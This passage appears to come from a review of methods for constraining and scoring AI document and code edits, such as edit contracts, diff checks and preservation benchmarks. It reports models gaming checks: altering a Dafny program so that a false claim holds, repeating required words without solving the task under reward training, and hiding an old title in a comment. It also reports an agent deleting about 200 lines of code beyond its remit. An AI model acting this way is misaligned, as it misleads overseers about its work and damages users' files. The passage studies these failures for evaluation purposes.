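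*CODESTRUCT* (Kim, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to code. An agent names a function or class and asks to insert, replace or remove it, and the tool rejects any result with invalid syntax before writing the file. On real bugs, this raised the success rates of larger models by 1.2 to 5 percentage points. It raised GPT-5-nano's by 20.8 points, mainly because that model had often failed to produce any patch with text-based tools. These figures measure whether agents fixed the bugs, so they don't show how much unrequested change the tool prevented. An agent that replaces a function can still change anything inside it.

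A permitted operation can also write the wrong content to an allowed location. *PatchOptic for Shared-State LLM Workflows with Projected Views and Verified Structured Updates* (Bai and Cai, 2026) describes a system that checks each JSON Patch before saving it, including where it writes and where it copies from. The second check stops an AI from copying a tenant's bank details into a public summary, but not from retyping them. Despite these checks, GPT-5-mini revealed some protected information in 27.6 percent of runs when it could see that information, and in 0.2 percent when the system hid it. Bai and Cai acknowledge that their checks don't catch an invented value that the rules allow, such as a rent of 13,500.

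The permitted area should closely match the required change, whatever the format. Tao and colleagues tested this with a model that fills gaps in existing code. With exactly the right gaps, the model solved 25.4 percent of tasks that needed several edits. When every gap was one line wider, so that the model had to regenerate some correct code, it solved 7.7 percent. When one necessary gap was missing, it solved 6.3 percent. A stronger model would probably cope better with the wider gaps, but it still couldn't make a required change outside the permitted area.

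### How REVGUARD checks an edit

REVGUARD, which Chen and colleagues tested on documents in LaTeX, a typesetting language for scientific papers, combines several of these safeguards in an edit contract:

C = (v, R, W, A, B, P).

In their example, the user wants to change a paper's title from "A Baseline Paper" to "A Transaction-Safe Paper", with the smallest possible edit and no change to the author or the body:

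| Field | Meaning | Title example |
|---|---|---|
| v | The version of the files that the contract applies to | The version the AI read |
| R | The files the edit may read | Not specified |
| W | The files the edit may write to, all of which must be in A | `main.tex` |
| A | The files that may differ afterwards | `main.tex` |
| B | The maximum number of changed lines | 2 |
| P | Exact strings that must survive, each tied to a file | The author line and two section labels |

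Replacing the title presumably uses up the one deleted line and one inserted line that the line limit allows, so the AI can't also change the body. Without the limit, it could rewrite every paragraph and still keep the three protected strings.

Users rarely write such contracts themselves, so REVGUARD has AI models write them:

1. One model reads the request and part of the document, then drafts a contract. Fixed checks reject a malformed draft, and the model gets one chance to repair it.
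2. A second model, with its own prompt, reviews the draft and proposes a revised contract.
3. A program with fixed rules combines the two. It removes redundant protections and keeps the draft's protections on editable files, unless they cover the text that the user asked to replace. It also checks that the protected strings occur in the original.
4. The editing model prepares its change in a temporary copy. It can't loosen the contract while a change is waiting there.
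5. A preview checks the files, the line limit and the protected strings. If the edit passes, the preview issues an identifier computed from the original version, the contract and the proposed text.
6. The system saves the edit only if the identifier still matches and nobody has changed the original.

If an edit changes after its preview, the identifier requires a new preview before the edit can be saved. Without this requirement, the changed version could reach the document unchecked.

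### Results with planted faults

The main test had 12 tasks, two editing models (GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5) and three kinds of contract, with two runs of each combination, for 144 runs. After the model had prepared its edit, the researchers planted a fault in each task, such as the removal of a protected subsection, and REVGUARD saved none of the faulty edits.

If these runs were independent, the rule of three would put the failure rate below about 2 percent. But they repeat only 12 tasks from two document templates, so the evidence is weaker than that. Each group of tasks also closely matches a field in the contract, such as the permitted files or the line limit. The test therefore shows that the system reliably enforces its rules, but not how many of the mistakes models make on their own would break those rules.

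The reviewing model made contracts less restrictive without weakening them. Chen and colleagues compared each contract with one they had written by hand. Before review, 24 of 48 allowed the intended edit without unnecessary restrictions, and afterwards 31 did. None got worse, and all 48 kept the necessary protections. But this didn't help the editing model complete more tasks:

| Contract | Runs that completed the task |
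|---|---|
| Drafted by a model | 46 of 48 |
| Drafted and reviewed | 46 of 48 |
| Written by hand | 44 of 48 |

Half of the drafts in the reviewed runs were too restrictive, but nearly all the runs that used unreviewed drafts succeeded, so the extra restrictions evidently rarely caused failures. Both failures with unreviewed drafts came from a contract that protected the old title and a comment after it, which ruled out the requested change. One editing model refused to continue. The other kept the old title in a comment, which satisfied the contract but not the user's request.

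Chen and colleagues suggest that the handwritten contracts did slightly worse because they were so tight, but their account of the failures gives this only limited support. Of the four failures, one was a safe refusal after a planted fault, and the other three came from badly written citation commands or models that ran out of steps. The difference of two runs could also be due to chance.

### Comparison with whole files, patches and Git

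A larger study used 30 new tasks, three editing models and five methods, with two runs of each combination, for 900 runs. At a reviewer's request, the researchers later added 180 runs with Git, the version control system that most programmers use:

| Method | Tasks completed | Planted faults saved |
|---|---|---|
| Whole file | 8 of 179 | 0 |
| Patch without safeguards | 46 of 180 | 132 |
| Patch tied to the existing content | 57 of 180 | 120 |
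| Git merge | 53 of 180 | 123 |
| Contract drafted by a model | 161 of 180 | 0 |
| Contract drafted and reviewed | 151 of 180 | 0 |

Whole-file editing saved no faults, but it completed too few tasks for this to count much in its favor. Patches also had low success rates, but they would probably complete far more tasks in ordinary use, where nobody plants faults. Of the 180 runs using patches without safeguards, 46 succeeded and 132 saved a fault, so planted faults seem to have caused almost all the failures.

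Git combines an AI's edit with a co-author's by comparing both with the version they started from. It reports a conflict if the two edits overlap, but it has no record of what the user permitted. The merge was clean in 176 of the 180 runs, and the other four never reached that step. Git completed all 36 runs that tested only whether it could combine an edit with newer changes. It completed just 17 of the other 144 runs, which produced all 123 saved faults.

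The formal result of the 900-run study is inconclusive. The researchers had decided in advance that every run with a reviewed contract must produce a valid one, and one run didn't. In that run, the reviewing model twice listed a string for protection that didn't occur in the document, because it had added extra escape characters. REVGUARD safely stopped before any editing began, but because the run broke the rule, the researchers treat the figures as descriptive. A revised version produced valid contracts in all 48 runs of a follow-up test, but the same error didn't recur there, so only a replay of the original response tested the fix.

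Runs with reviewed contracts also completed ten fewer tasks than runs with unreviewed ones. Review cost less than a cent per run in the main test, but there is no evidence yet that it helps users complete their edits.

These models are all small or old by the standards of late 2026, and stronger ones might write better contracts and need less protection. The tasks were short edits to LaTeX documents, and nobody checked whether the resulting text was true. REVGUARD can save a false figure to the document if a user asks for one or a model invents one within the permitted lines.

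### Rejecting edits when the user asked only for additions

Checking is simpler when the AI should only add to the original without changing it. *DafnyPro* (Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche, 2026) has language models add annotations to programs written in Dafny, to help Dafny's verifier prove that the programs meet their specifications. An annotation might state a condition that holds on every pass through a loop.

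Models sometimes change the program instead of correcting a false claim about it. In one example, a loop begins with `b := a+1`, and the model wrote a claim that `b` never exceeds `n`. That is false when `a` equals `n`, because `b` then starts at `n+1`. The model kept the claim and changed the first line to `b := a`. A proof of the altered program would be no use to someone running the original.

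DafnyPro's diff check uses Dafny's own parser to remove the annotations from the model's output, then compares what is left with the original program. It rejects any difference before the verifier runs. The original includes the specification, so a model can't succeed by weakening that either. A check still has to limit which annotations it permits, and it should reject Dafny's `assume` statement, which makes the verifier accept a claim without proof, much like `sorry` in Lean.

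A proper parser matters because simpler methods make mistakes. An earlier benchmark removed annotations with makeshift rules, which sometimes deleted the first line of an annotation and left the rest. Banerjee and colleagues found that 70 of the benchmark's 782 programs didn't compile as a result. They also say that undetected cheating inflated some earlier success rates.

The same method works for other additions. If someone asks an AI to add comments to the `shipping` function, a checker can remove the comments from both versions and compare the remaining code. That would catch `>=` becoming `>` without running any tests.

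### An order for the checks

Here too, the cheapest checks should come first. In Yang's tests, compiling a short paper took about 0.2 seconds, while a model call and compilation together took between 1.4 and 27 seconds, depending on the model. A practical order is:

| Check | If it fails |
|---|---|
| 1. The original hasn't changed since the AI read it | Reject the edit and start from the new version |
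| 2. Each change applies in exactly one place | Ask the AI for a more precise edit |
| 3. Only permitted places have changed, within the size limit | Repair and recheck, or ask the user if the task needs a wider scope |
| 4. The protected text is the same after normalization | Restore it and recheck |
| 5. The requested change and its required consequences are present | Repair and recheck |
| 6. The file opens, parses or compiles | Repair and recheck |
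| 7. The tests pass, or the plan is feasible | Repair and recheck |
| 8. Reworded sentences keep their meaning | Repair clear errors and ask a person about doubtful ones |

Before saving, the program should repeat the first check and confirm that the edit is exactly the one it tested.

Some of these checks are easy to get wrong. LaTeX can produce a PDF even after an error, so Yang's system also searches the log for fatal errors. The system also checks that every citation exists, but in one run a model replaced an invented citation with a real one that belonged to a different claim, and the edit passed. Only a check of meaning, or a reader who knows the sources, would catch that mistake.

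A repaired edit should go through all the checks again, including the one for the requested change. In Chen and colleagues' follow-up test, a model had to change the heading "What is Deep Learning?" and restore a subsection that a planted fault had removed. It restored the subsection but changed the same words in a comment instead of the heading. The edit met the contract, and only the separate check for the requested change caught the mistake.

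The number of repair attempts also needs a limit, and the system must not switch to a less restricted kind of edit when they run out. Yang's system rewrites the whole section when a small edit fails, which brings back the danger it was built to avoid. In the first test with a live model, 25 percent of jobs would have ended in this fallback. In every case, the model had tried to delete a line by replacing it with nothing, which the edit format didn't allow. Telling the model to turn the line into a comment instead eliminated the fallbacks for that model, but another model still needed the fallback in 12.5 percent of jobs, mostly because of a different kind of fault.

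If the contract rules out something the user asked for, as it did with the old title, retrying won't help, so the AI should return the original text and ask the user how to proceed.

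## Scoring models on instructions that say what not to change

Developers usually use a benchmark to measure how well a model follows instructions. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known one, IFEval. Its 541 prompts each contain one or more instructions that a short program can check, such as "write in more than 400 words". Some of the 25 kinds of instruction are prohibitions, including one against commas, but nearly all 25 concern only the text the model produces.

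IFEval counts success both by instruction and by prompt. GPT-4 followed 83.6 percent of the individual instructions, but it followed every instruction in only 76.9 percent of the prompts.

It also has a strict and a loose version of each check. A model told to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake" might put the sentence in bold, and the extra asterisks would make an exact comparison fail. The loose version therefore tries removing asterisks, the first line and the last line, and accepts the response if any of the resulting texts passes. This avoids some false alarms but misses some violations. If the limit is 100 words, a 105-word response passes if its first line has at least five words. A loose check of a rewritten lease could accept an extra final clause that lets the landlord enter at any time, because the lease passes once that last line is removed.

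### Why a preservation check needs two texts

A program can check whether a rewritten lease follows "don't mention pets" by reading the new lease alone. To check "don't change the pet rule", it also needs the old lease and a method for comparing the two. Most of IFEval's checks are of the first kind and test a condition c(y) on the output *y*. A preservation check is of the second kind and tests a relation r(x, y) between the original *x* and the rewrite *y*.

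One of IFEval's instructions does require the checker to compare the response with the prompt, because the model must repeat the request word for word before answering. A benchmark designer can also turn some preservation instructions into ordinary output checks, for instance by requiring the new lease to contain "The tenant may keep one cat." But someone has to copy that sentence from the original first, and the check covers only the copied text.

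*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduces IFBench, a harder benchmark with 58 new constraints. Leading models of the time scored below 50 percent on it, though some small models scored over 80 percent on IFEval. The researchers conclude that most models had overfitted to IFEval's few constraints.

In part of IFBench, the model must rewrite an earlier answer to satisfy a new constraint, such as including exactly three numbers. The checker verifies only that the rewrite meets this constraint, not whether it preserves the rest of the answer. A model rewriting a tiramisu recipe could delete most of the quantities, or return a different recipe, and still pass.

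*LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) attaches each constraint to one section of a document, so a model might have to write one section in German and mention tournaments three times in another. The benchmark also checks whether each section covers the right content. This is closer to what a preservation test needs, because instructions to preserve something also apply to specific parts of a document. But the model writes each document from scratch, so there is no original to preserve. Goldstein and colleagues suggest follow-up edits as a future extension.

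### Three scores and a joint pass

Each task in a preservation test needs an original, a request and an edit contract. The scorer can then report the share of requested changes the model made, the share of required consequences it carried out, and the share of protected parts it kept, much as Kruthof does for manuscripts. It should also report a *joint pass*, which requires all three shares to be 100%.

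Some tasks should also be scored on whether the agent asks for clarification. Eight of Wu and Wu's fifty hardest tasks require the agent to ask first, and the question counts for 10 percent of the task's score.

Deliberately bad programs like Kruthof's can show whether the scores work. Take the seven-clause lease again, with a landlord who wants the deposit to rise with the rent. The protected parts are the five other clauses and the remaining wording of clauses 3 and 4, which makes seven:

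| Method | Requested change | Required consequence | Protected parts kept | Joint pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return the lease unchanged | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 7 of 7 | No |
| Replace "1,200" with "1,350" everywhere | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 7 of 7 | No |
| Write a new lease from a summary of the old one | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | Perhaps 2 of 7 | No |
| Correct both figures, but change "one cat" to "one pet" | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 6 of 7 | No |
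| Correct both figures and nothing else | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 7 of 7 | Yes |

If the unchanged lease gets a good overall score, the benchmark rewards doing nothing. If replacing strings is enough to pass most tasks, those tasks are too easy to show whether a model can find the consequences of a change. If the lease written from a summary gets a high preservation score, the comparison behind that score is too loose.

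A model must also meet every constraint in a single draft to pass. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) applies this rule when it gives models several attempts to revise a draft to an exact length while keeping certain words. Without the rule, a model could reach the right length by deleting a required word, restore the word in the next draft, and get credit for both.

### From separate rates to a joint rate

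Suppose a request lists ten things to preserve, and a model keeps each of them 98 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, it keeps all ten with probability

0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82.

The joint rate is 98 percent if the failures all fall in the same rewrites, and 100 − 10 × 2 = 80 percent if no two failures fall in the same rewrite. In a long document, a model that keeps each of 200 sentences 99.9 percent of the time keeps all of them only about 82 percent of the time, if the failures are independent.

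Two separate rates can leave the joint rate very uncertain. If a share *a* of rewrites gets the target right and a share *b* preserves everything else, the joint rate *J* satisfies

max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ J ≤ min(a, b).

Ding and colleagues' best agent on Word documents had separate pass rates of 40.7 and 89.6 percent. By this rule, its rate of passing both checks was between 30.3 and 40.7 percent. If the failures were independent, the rate would be 36.5 percent, but the two figures don't show that they were.

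A benchmark can remove the uncertainty by publishing four counts. Wu and Wu give them for WorkBuddy, an AI office agent, on 70 tasks of medium difficulty:

| | Preservation perfect | Preservation imperfect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target perfect | 37 | 8 | 45 |
| Target imperfect | 11 | 14 | 25 |
| Total | 48 | 22 | 70 |

The joint rate is 37 of 70, or 53 percent. Multiplying the separate rates, 64 and 69 percent, gives 44 percent. The product is too low because WorkBuddy's two kinds of failure tended to occur in the same files.

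Multiplying averages over several models can be much further off. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave 15 models up to twelve constraints at a time. With eight constraints, the models kept each one 40.7 percent of the time on average and kept all eight 5.7 percent of the time, while multiplying the averages (0.407⁸) predicts only 0.08 percent. The 40.7 percent figure matches the one in the Word test by coincidence.

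This doesn't necessarily contradict Vasileva's finding that failures of different constraints are nearly independent. Suppose one model keeps each constraint 70 percent of the time and another 10 percent, for an average of 40 percent. The stronger model keeps all eight 5.8 percent of the time and the weaker one almost never, so the average joint rate is 2.9 percent, about 44 times the 0.4⁸ we would get by multiplying the average. Measuring the joint rate directly is better, but anyone who estimates it by multiplication should do so separately for each model, and preferably for each kind of task.

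### Averages, worst cases and harm

On Wu and Wu's twenty easy spreadsheet tasks, WorkBuddy and Codex both averaged 96 points out of 100, but WorkBuddy passed 19 tasks and Codex passed 12. Codex lost 10 points on each of eight files because a hidden worksheet became visible. WorkBuddy must have lost its 80 points on one file. A user might reasonably prefer small errors in eight files to a large error in one, or the reverse, so neither the average nor the number of passes is enough to choose between the two models.

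The joint pass can also be too coarse, because it gives the same result to an agent that did half the work and one that returned nothing useful. None of the three agents in the study passed any of the fifty hardest tasks, although their average scores ranged from 44 to 51.

Averages are still the more dangerous figure to report alone. Wu and Wu took correct solutions to their easy tasks and added an unrelated change to each. These files averaged 90 points, because preserving the rest of the file was worth only 10. A reader could easily assume from that score that the edit was safe to accept.

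Neither figure measures harm. Suppose one model changes the date style in 20 of 100 leases, and another deletes "not" from "may not sublet" in 2 of 100. The second model scores higher, because it preserves 98 percent of the leases and the first preserves 80 percent. But if the landlord considers a missing "not" 50 times as bad as a changed date, the second model does five times as much harm (2 × 50 = 100, compared with 20). The first model does less harm whenever a missing "not" is more than 10 times as bad as a changed date, so the landlord doesn't need a precise weight to choose.

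A benchmark designer can't know how much weight each user gives to each kind of change. Laban and colleagues' deletion tests make their scores sensitive to lost content, but they don't measure how much a cook would mind losing the tips from a recipe. A practical compromise is to publish separate results for each kind of change so that users can apply their own weights. A rewrite should fail automatically if it makes a change that nothing should offset, such as reversing a prohibition.

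### Scoring only the successful edits

Measuring preservation only when the requested edit succeeded, as Zhu and colleagues do, deals with no-ops but leaves out some of the worst damage.

In WorkBuddy's 70 tasks, preservation was perfect in 37 of the 45 files with a perfect target (82 percent), but in only 69 percent of all 70 files. More than half of the files with an imperfect target also had a preservation failure, and a real user would have received those files too.

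This selection can also reverse a comparison between models. Suppose a benchmark has 60 easy tasks and 40 hard ones:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy edits completed | 60 | 60 |
| Of these, everything else preserved | 57 | 58 |
| Hard edits completed | 0 | 30 |
| Of these, everything else preserved | None completed | 24 |
| Preservation rate among completed edits | 57 of 60 = 95% | 82 of 90 = 91% |
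| Joint rate over all 100 tasks | 57% | 82% |

Model B preserves more on the easy tasks and completes 30 hard ones that Model A can't, yet its preservation rate looks worse. The joint rate over all tasks avoids this problem. To compare preservation alone, researchers can use only the tasks that both models completed, where the rates are 95 percent for Model A and 97 percent for Model B.

### Measuring the checker's own errors

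A preservation score also reflects mistakes by the checker. To measure misses, evaluators can take rewrites known to be correct, add one collateral change to each, and count how many the checker accepts. To measure false alarms, they can instead make one harmless change to each, such as "June 1" for "1 June" where the edit contract allows it, and count how many the checker rejects. Each test should contain only one change so that a rejection shows which change the checker noticed.

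Wu and Wu's checker rejected all fifty files with a planted change. By the rule of three, its miss rate could still be as high as about 6 percent, and that bound applies only to changes like the planted ones. The checker also accepted all fifty reference solutions, but the references and the checks may share the same assumptions. Its false alarms over a rounded number and a missing phrase appeared only in real outputs, so it would be better if someone who hasn't seen the checker wrote the harmless variants.

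Planted errors can look unnatural. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026) describes a test set for checkers, built by altering instructions to obtain responses that break them. To test preservation, one could alter the original text instead. If someone edits the old lease to allow two cats, a rewrite that correctly kept "one cat" now contains a collateral change, but its wording is still the model's own.

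Once the error rates are known, a researcher can correct the score. Let *T* be the true share of rewrites that preserve everything, *f* the share of good rewrites the checker rejects, and *m* the share of damaged ones it accepts. The reported share is

R = T(1 − f) + (1 − T)m, so T = (R − m) / (1 − f − m).

Suppose the true rate is 90 percent, and the checker rejects 5 percent of good rewrites and accepts 20 percent of damaged ones. It will report 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 87.5 percent. For a better model with a true rate of 98 percent, it will report 93.5 percent, so a true difference of 8 points shrinks to 6. Correcting both scores with the same error rates works only if the checker has those error rates on both models. If the checker is an AI judge that tends to approve one model's style, each model needs its own error rates.

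Small error rates also add up across a document. If a judge wrongly flags 1 percent of unchanged clauses and checks ten clauses separately, it will reject nearly 10 percent of perfect rewrites, assuming its errors are independent.

Goldstein and colleagues compared their AI judge with human annotators and found an F1 score of 0.73, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines two rates, the share of the judge's positive verdicts that were right and the share of actual positives it found. It is useful for comparing judges, but the correction above requires separate figures for misses and false alarms.

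### What happens when models train on the score

A model trained on a score can learn to exploit what the score doesn't measure. Pyatkin and colleagues trained models with rewards for satisfying verifiable constraints. One prompt contained a math problem about a flower shop and required certain words in the response, including "interview" and "shoulder". The trained model repeated the required words in bold over and over without solving the problem.

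Goldstein and colleagues found the same tendency when they trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the constraints from Pyatkin and colleagues' training set. The reward reached its maximum of 1.0 while the typical response shrank from 114 words to 28.5. Responses didn't shrink this way when training also rewarded the right content. The prompts differed in other ways too, but a version with a more similar format also avoided the shrinkage.

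The easiest way for a model to score well on preservation is to return the original text unchanged. Suppose half the reward is for making the requested change and half is for preserving everything else. A model that makes the change correctly 60 percent of the time and preserves everything else 30 percent of the time scores 0.45 on average. Returning the original scores 0.5, so training would push the model to stop editing.

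Rewarding a model only when it both makes the requested change and preserves the rest removes that incentive, but on tasks as hard as Wu and Wu's fifty, where no agent passed, the model would get no reward to learn from. A compromise is to give points for preservation only if the requested change succeeds, and to subtract points for any damage done by a failed edit. An unchanged document would then score zero. A model unsure of its edit might still leave the document unchanged, but for a lease that is better than a damaging guess, especially if the model gets some credit for asking a question.

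Another shortcut is to put changes where the checker doesn't look. If it ignores comments, a model could learn to leave unwanted text in them. One of Chen and colleagues' models left an old title in a comment even without being trained against such a checker. Some checks should therefore be used only for testing. Pyatkin and colleagues keep the 29 constraints in their training set separate from the 58 in IFBench for a similar reason.

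They also tried adding a general reward for response quality. On a separate test of quality, the model scored 33.5 before training, 31.6 after training with this reward, and 21.3 after training without it. But with the reward, the model kept only about a quarter of the improvement on IFBench, though the two training runs may have differed in length. Zhu and colleagues' penalty for large edits worked better, since their model edited less and fixed about as many bugs. Training on preservation can evidently work when the reward also penalizes inaction.

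### Whether unstated invariants should count

There is a good case for counting a newly visible hidden worksheet as an error even though nobody mentioned it, because "keep the rest as it is" covers everything the user didn't list. Some evaluations already score unstated requirements. The *Jais 2* report (2026) on Arabic-centered models gives a response zero if it is in the wrong language or incoherent, however many explicit instructions it follows.

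Coding agents can meet unstated expectations about what to leave unchanged. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*'s code-writing tasks, Claude Code rarely reworded a function's description, while another agent did so in most runs. A benchmark that ignored these expectations would not detect that difference.

The argument against scoring models this way is that a model may lose points only because the scorer interpreted the user's wishes differently. In one of Wu and Wu's tasks, the user asked for cancelled flights to be listed separately. Codex added a row for them, and the checker marked the row as an unauthorized change. Kruthof's two human raters agreed no more than chance would predict on which sentences should have changed. A model that loses points for reasonable guesses could learn to change too little and miss changes that the requested edit makes necessary.

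*Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) provides evidence for both sides. It tested agents on projects whose instruction files no longer matched the code. In 20 of 80 runs, Codex CLI rewrote the existing code to match the file, typically removing about 200 lines, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20 runs. Claude Code never rewrote the existing code, so an agent can avoid this damage without being told. But Codex CLI also stopped rewriting it after the researchers added one sentence to make agents follow the code, so users could have prevented the damage, and the agent was following a written instruction when it rewrote the code.

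The wording of the request should decide most cases. If the user wrote "change nothing else", the hidden worksheet is covered, even though the user didn't name it. If the user wrote only "tidy this file", a scorer should penalize the model for changing something the user didn't mention only when several people, working separately and before seeing any outputs, agree that it had to stay the same. Other changes can go in a separate column that doesn't affect the pass rate, and a model shouldn't lose points for asking whether a doubtful change is allowed.

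### Keeping prohibitions as instructions and conversations grow

Instructions to leave something alone often come with many others. GPT-5.5, the strongest model in Vasileva's test, met all its constraints less than half the time once there were seven. Twelve of the 15 models fell below half with three or fewer. Asking models to plan first didn't help, and letting them correct themselves or try five times delayed the drop by only one or two constraints. But these constraints included avoiding a letter throughout an essay, which is probably much harder than leaving a paragraph alone.

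Strong models seem to handle constraints spread across a document better than weaker models do. Goldstein and colleagues kept the number of constraints on one section fixed and added more elsewhere. With each increase, the section's score fell by about 1.5 percent for GPT-5.5 and 5.5 percent for GPT-5 nano. GPT-5.5's average score was 0.96 when the constraints applied to single sections and 0.71 when they applied to the whole document. "Keep everything else the same" also applies to the whole document, so good results on section-level constraints may not carry over to that instruction.

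*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) found that accuracy also dropped as conversations grew longer, by more than 11 percent even with one constraint and by more than 40 percent with several.

Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, argues that prohibitions are the ones that fail. In each test, a model read a file of eight formatting rules at the start of a conversation about a server fault, and later had to write a long report. These are the shares of reports that followed some of the rules:

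| Rule | Mistral Large 3, turn 5 | Turn 25 | Qwen 3.5, turn 5 | Turn 25 | Gemma 4, every turn tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bullet points | 73% | 20% | 60% | 10% | 100% |
| No code blocks | 100% | 53% | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Never write "however" | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Include the incident number | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| End with a set marker | 100% | 100% | 47% | 33% | 100% |

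The results are more mixed than the paper's title suggests. The ban on bullet points failed badly in two of these models, but the ban on "however" held, and Qwen followed one of the requirements poorly throughout. A better explanation may be how strongly a rule conflicts with what the model would normally write. Reports about server faults, for example, usually contain lists. The model may also copy earlier violations, which stay in the conversation.

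Two studies suggest that models follow instructions less reliably when the instructions go against their habits. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, told a small Qwen model not to use particular words. The model broke the rule in 5 percent of samples when it was unlikely to use the word anyway, and in 44 percent when it was very likely to. *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) found that models almost always followed constraints that matched their usual habits, but followed other constraints much less often. If the same holds for preservation, models that habitually rewrite whatever they are given will have the most trouble following "leave this paragraph alone."

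*Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026) treats repeating a constraint and obeying it as separate abilities. A benchmark should score them separately too, because asking a model whether it remembers an instruction doesn't adequately test whether it follows it.

These studies mostly test rules about new text. In a direct test of preservation, the user would protect a paragraph once and then request ten edits to other parts of the document. After each edit, the evaluator would compare the paragraph with the wording the user protected. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) keeps a constraint in force until the user changes or withdraws it, which is a suitable rule for this test.
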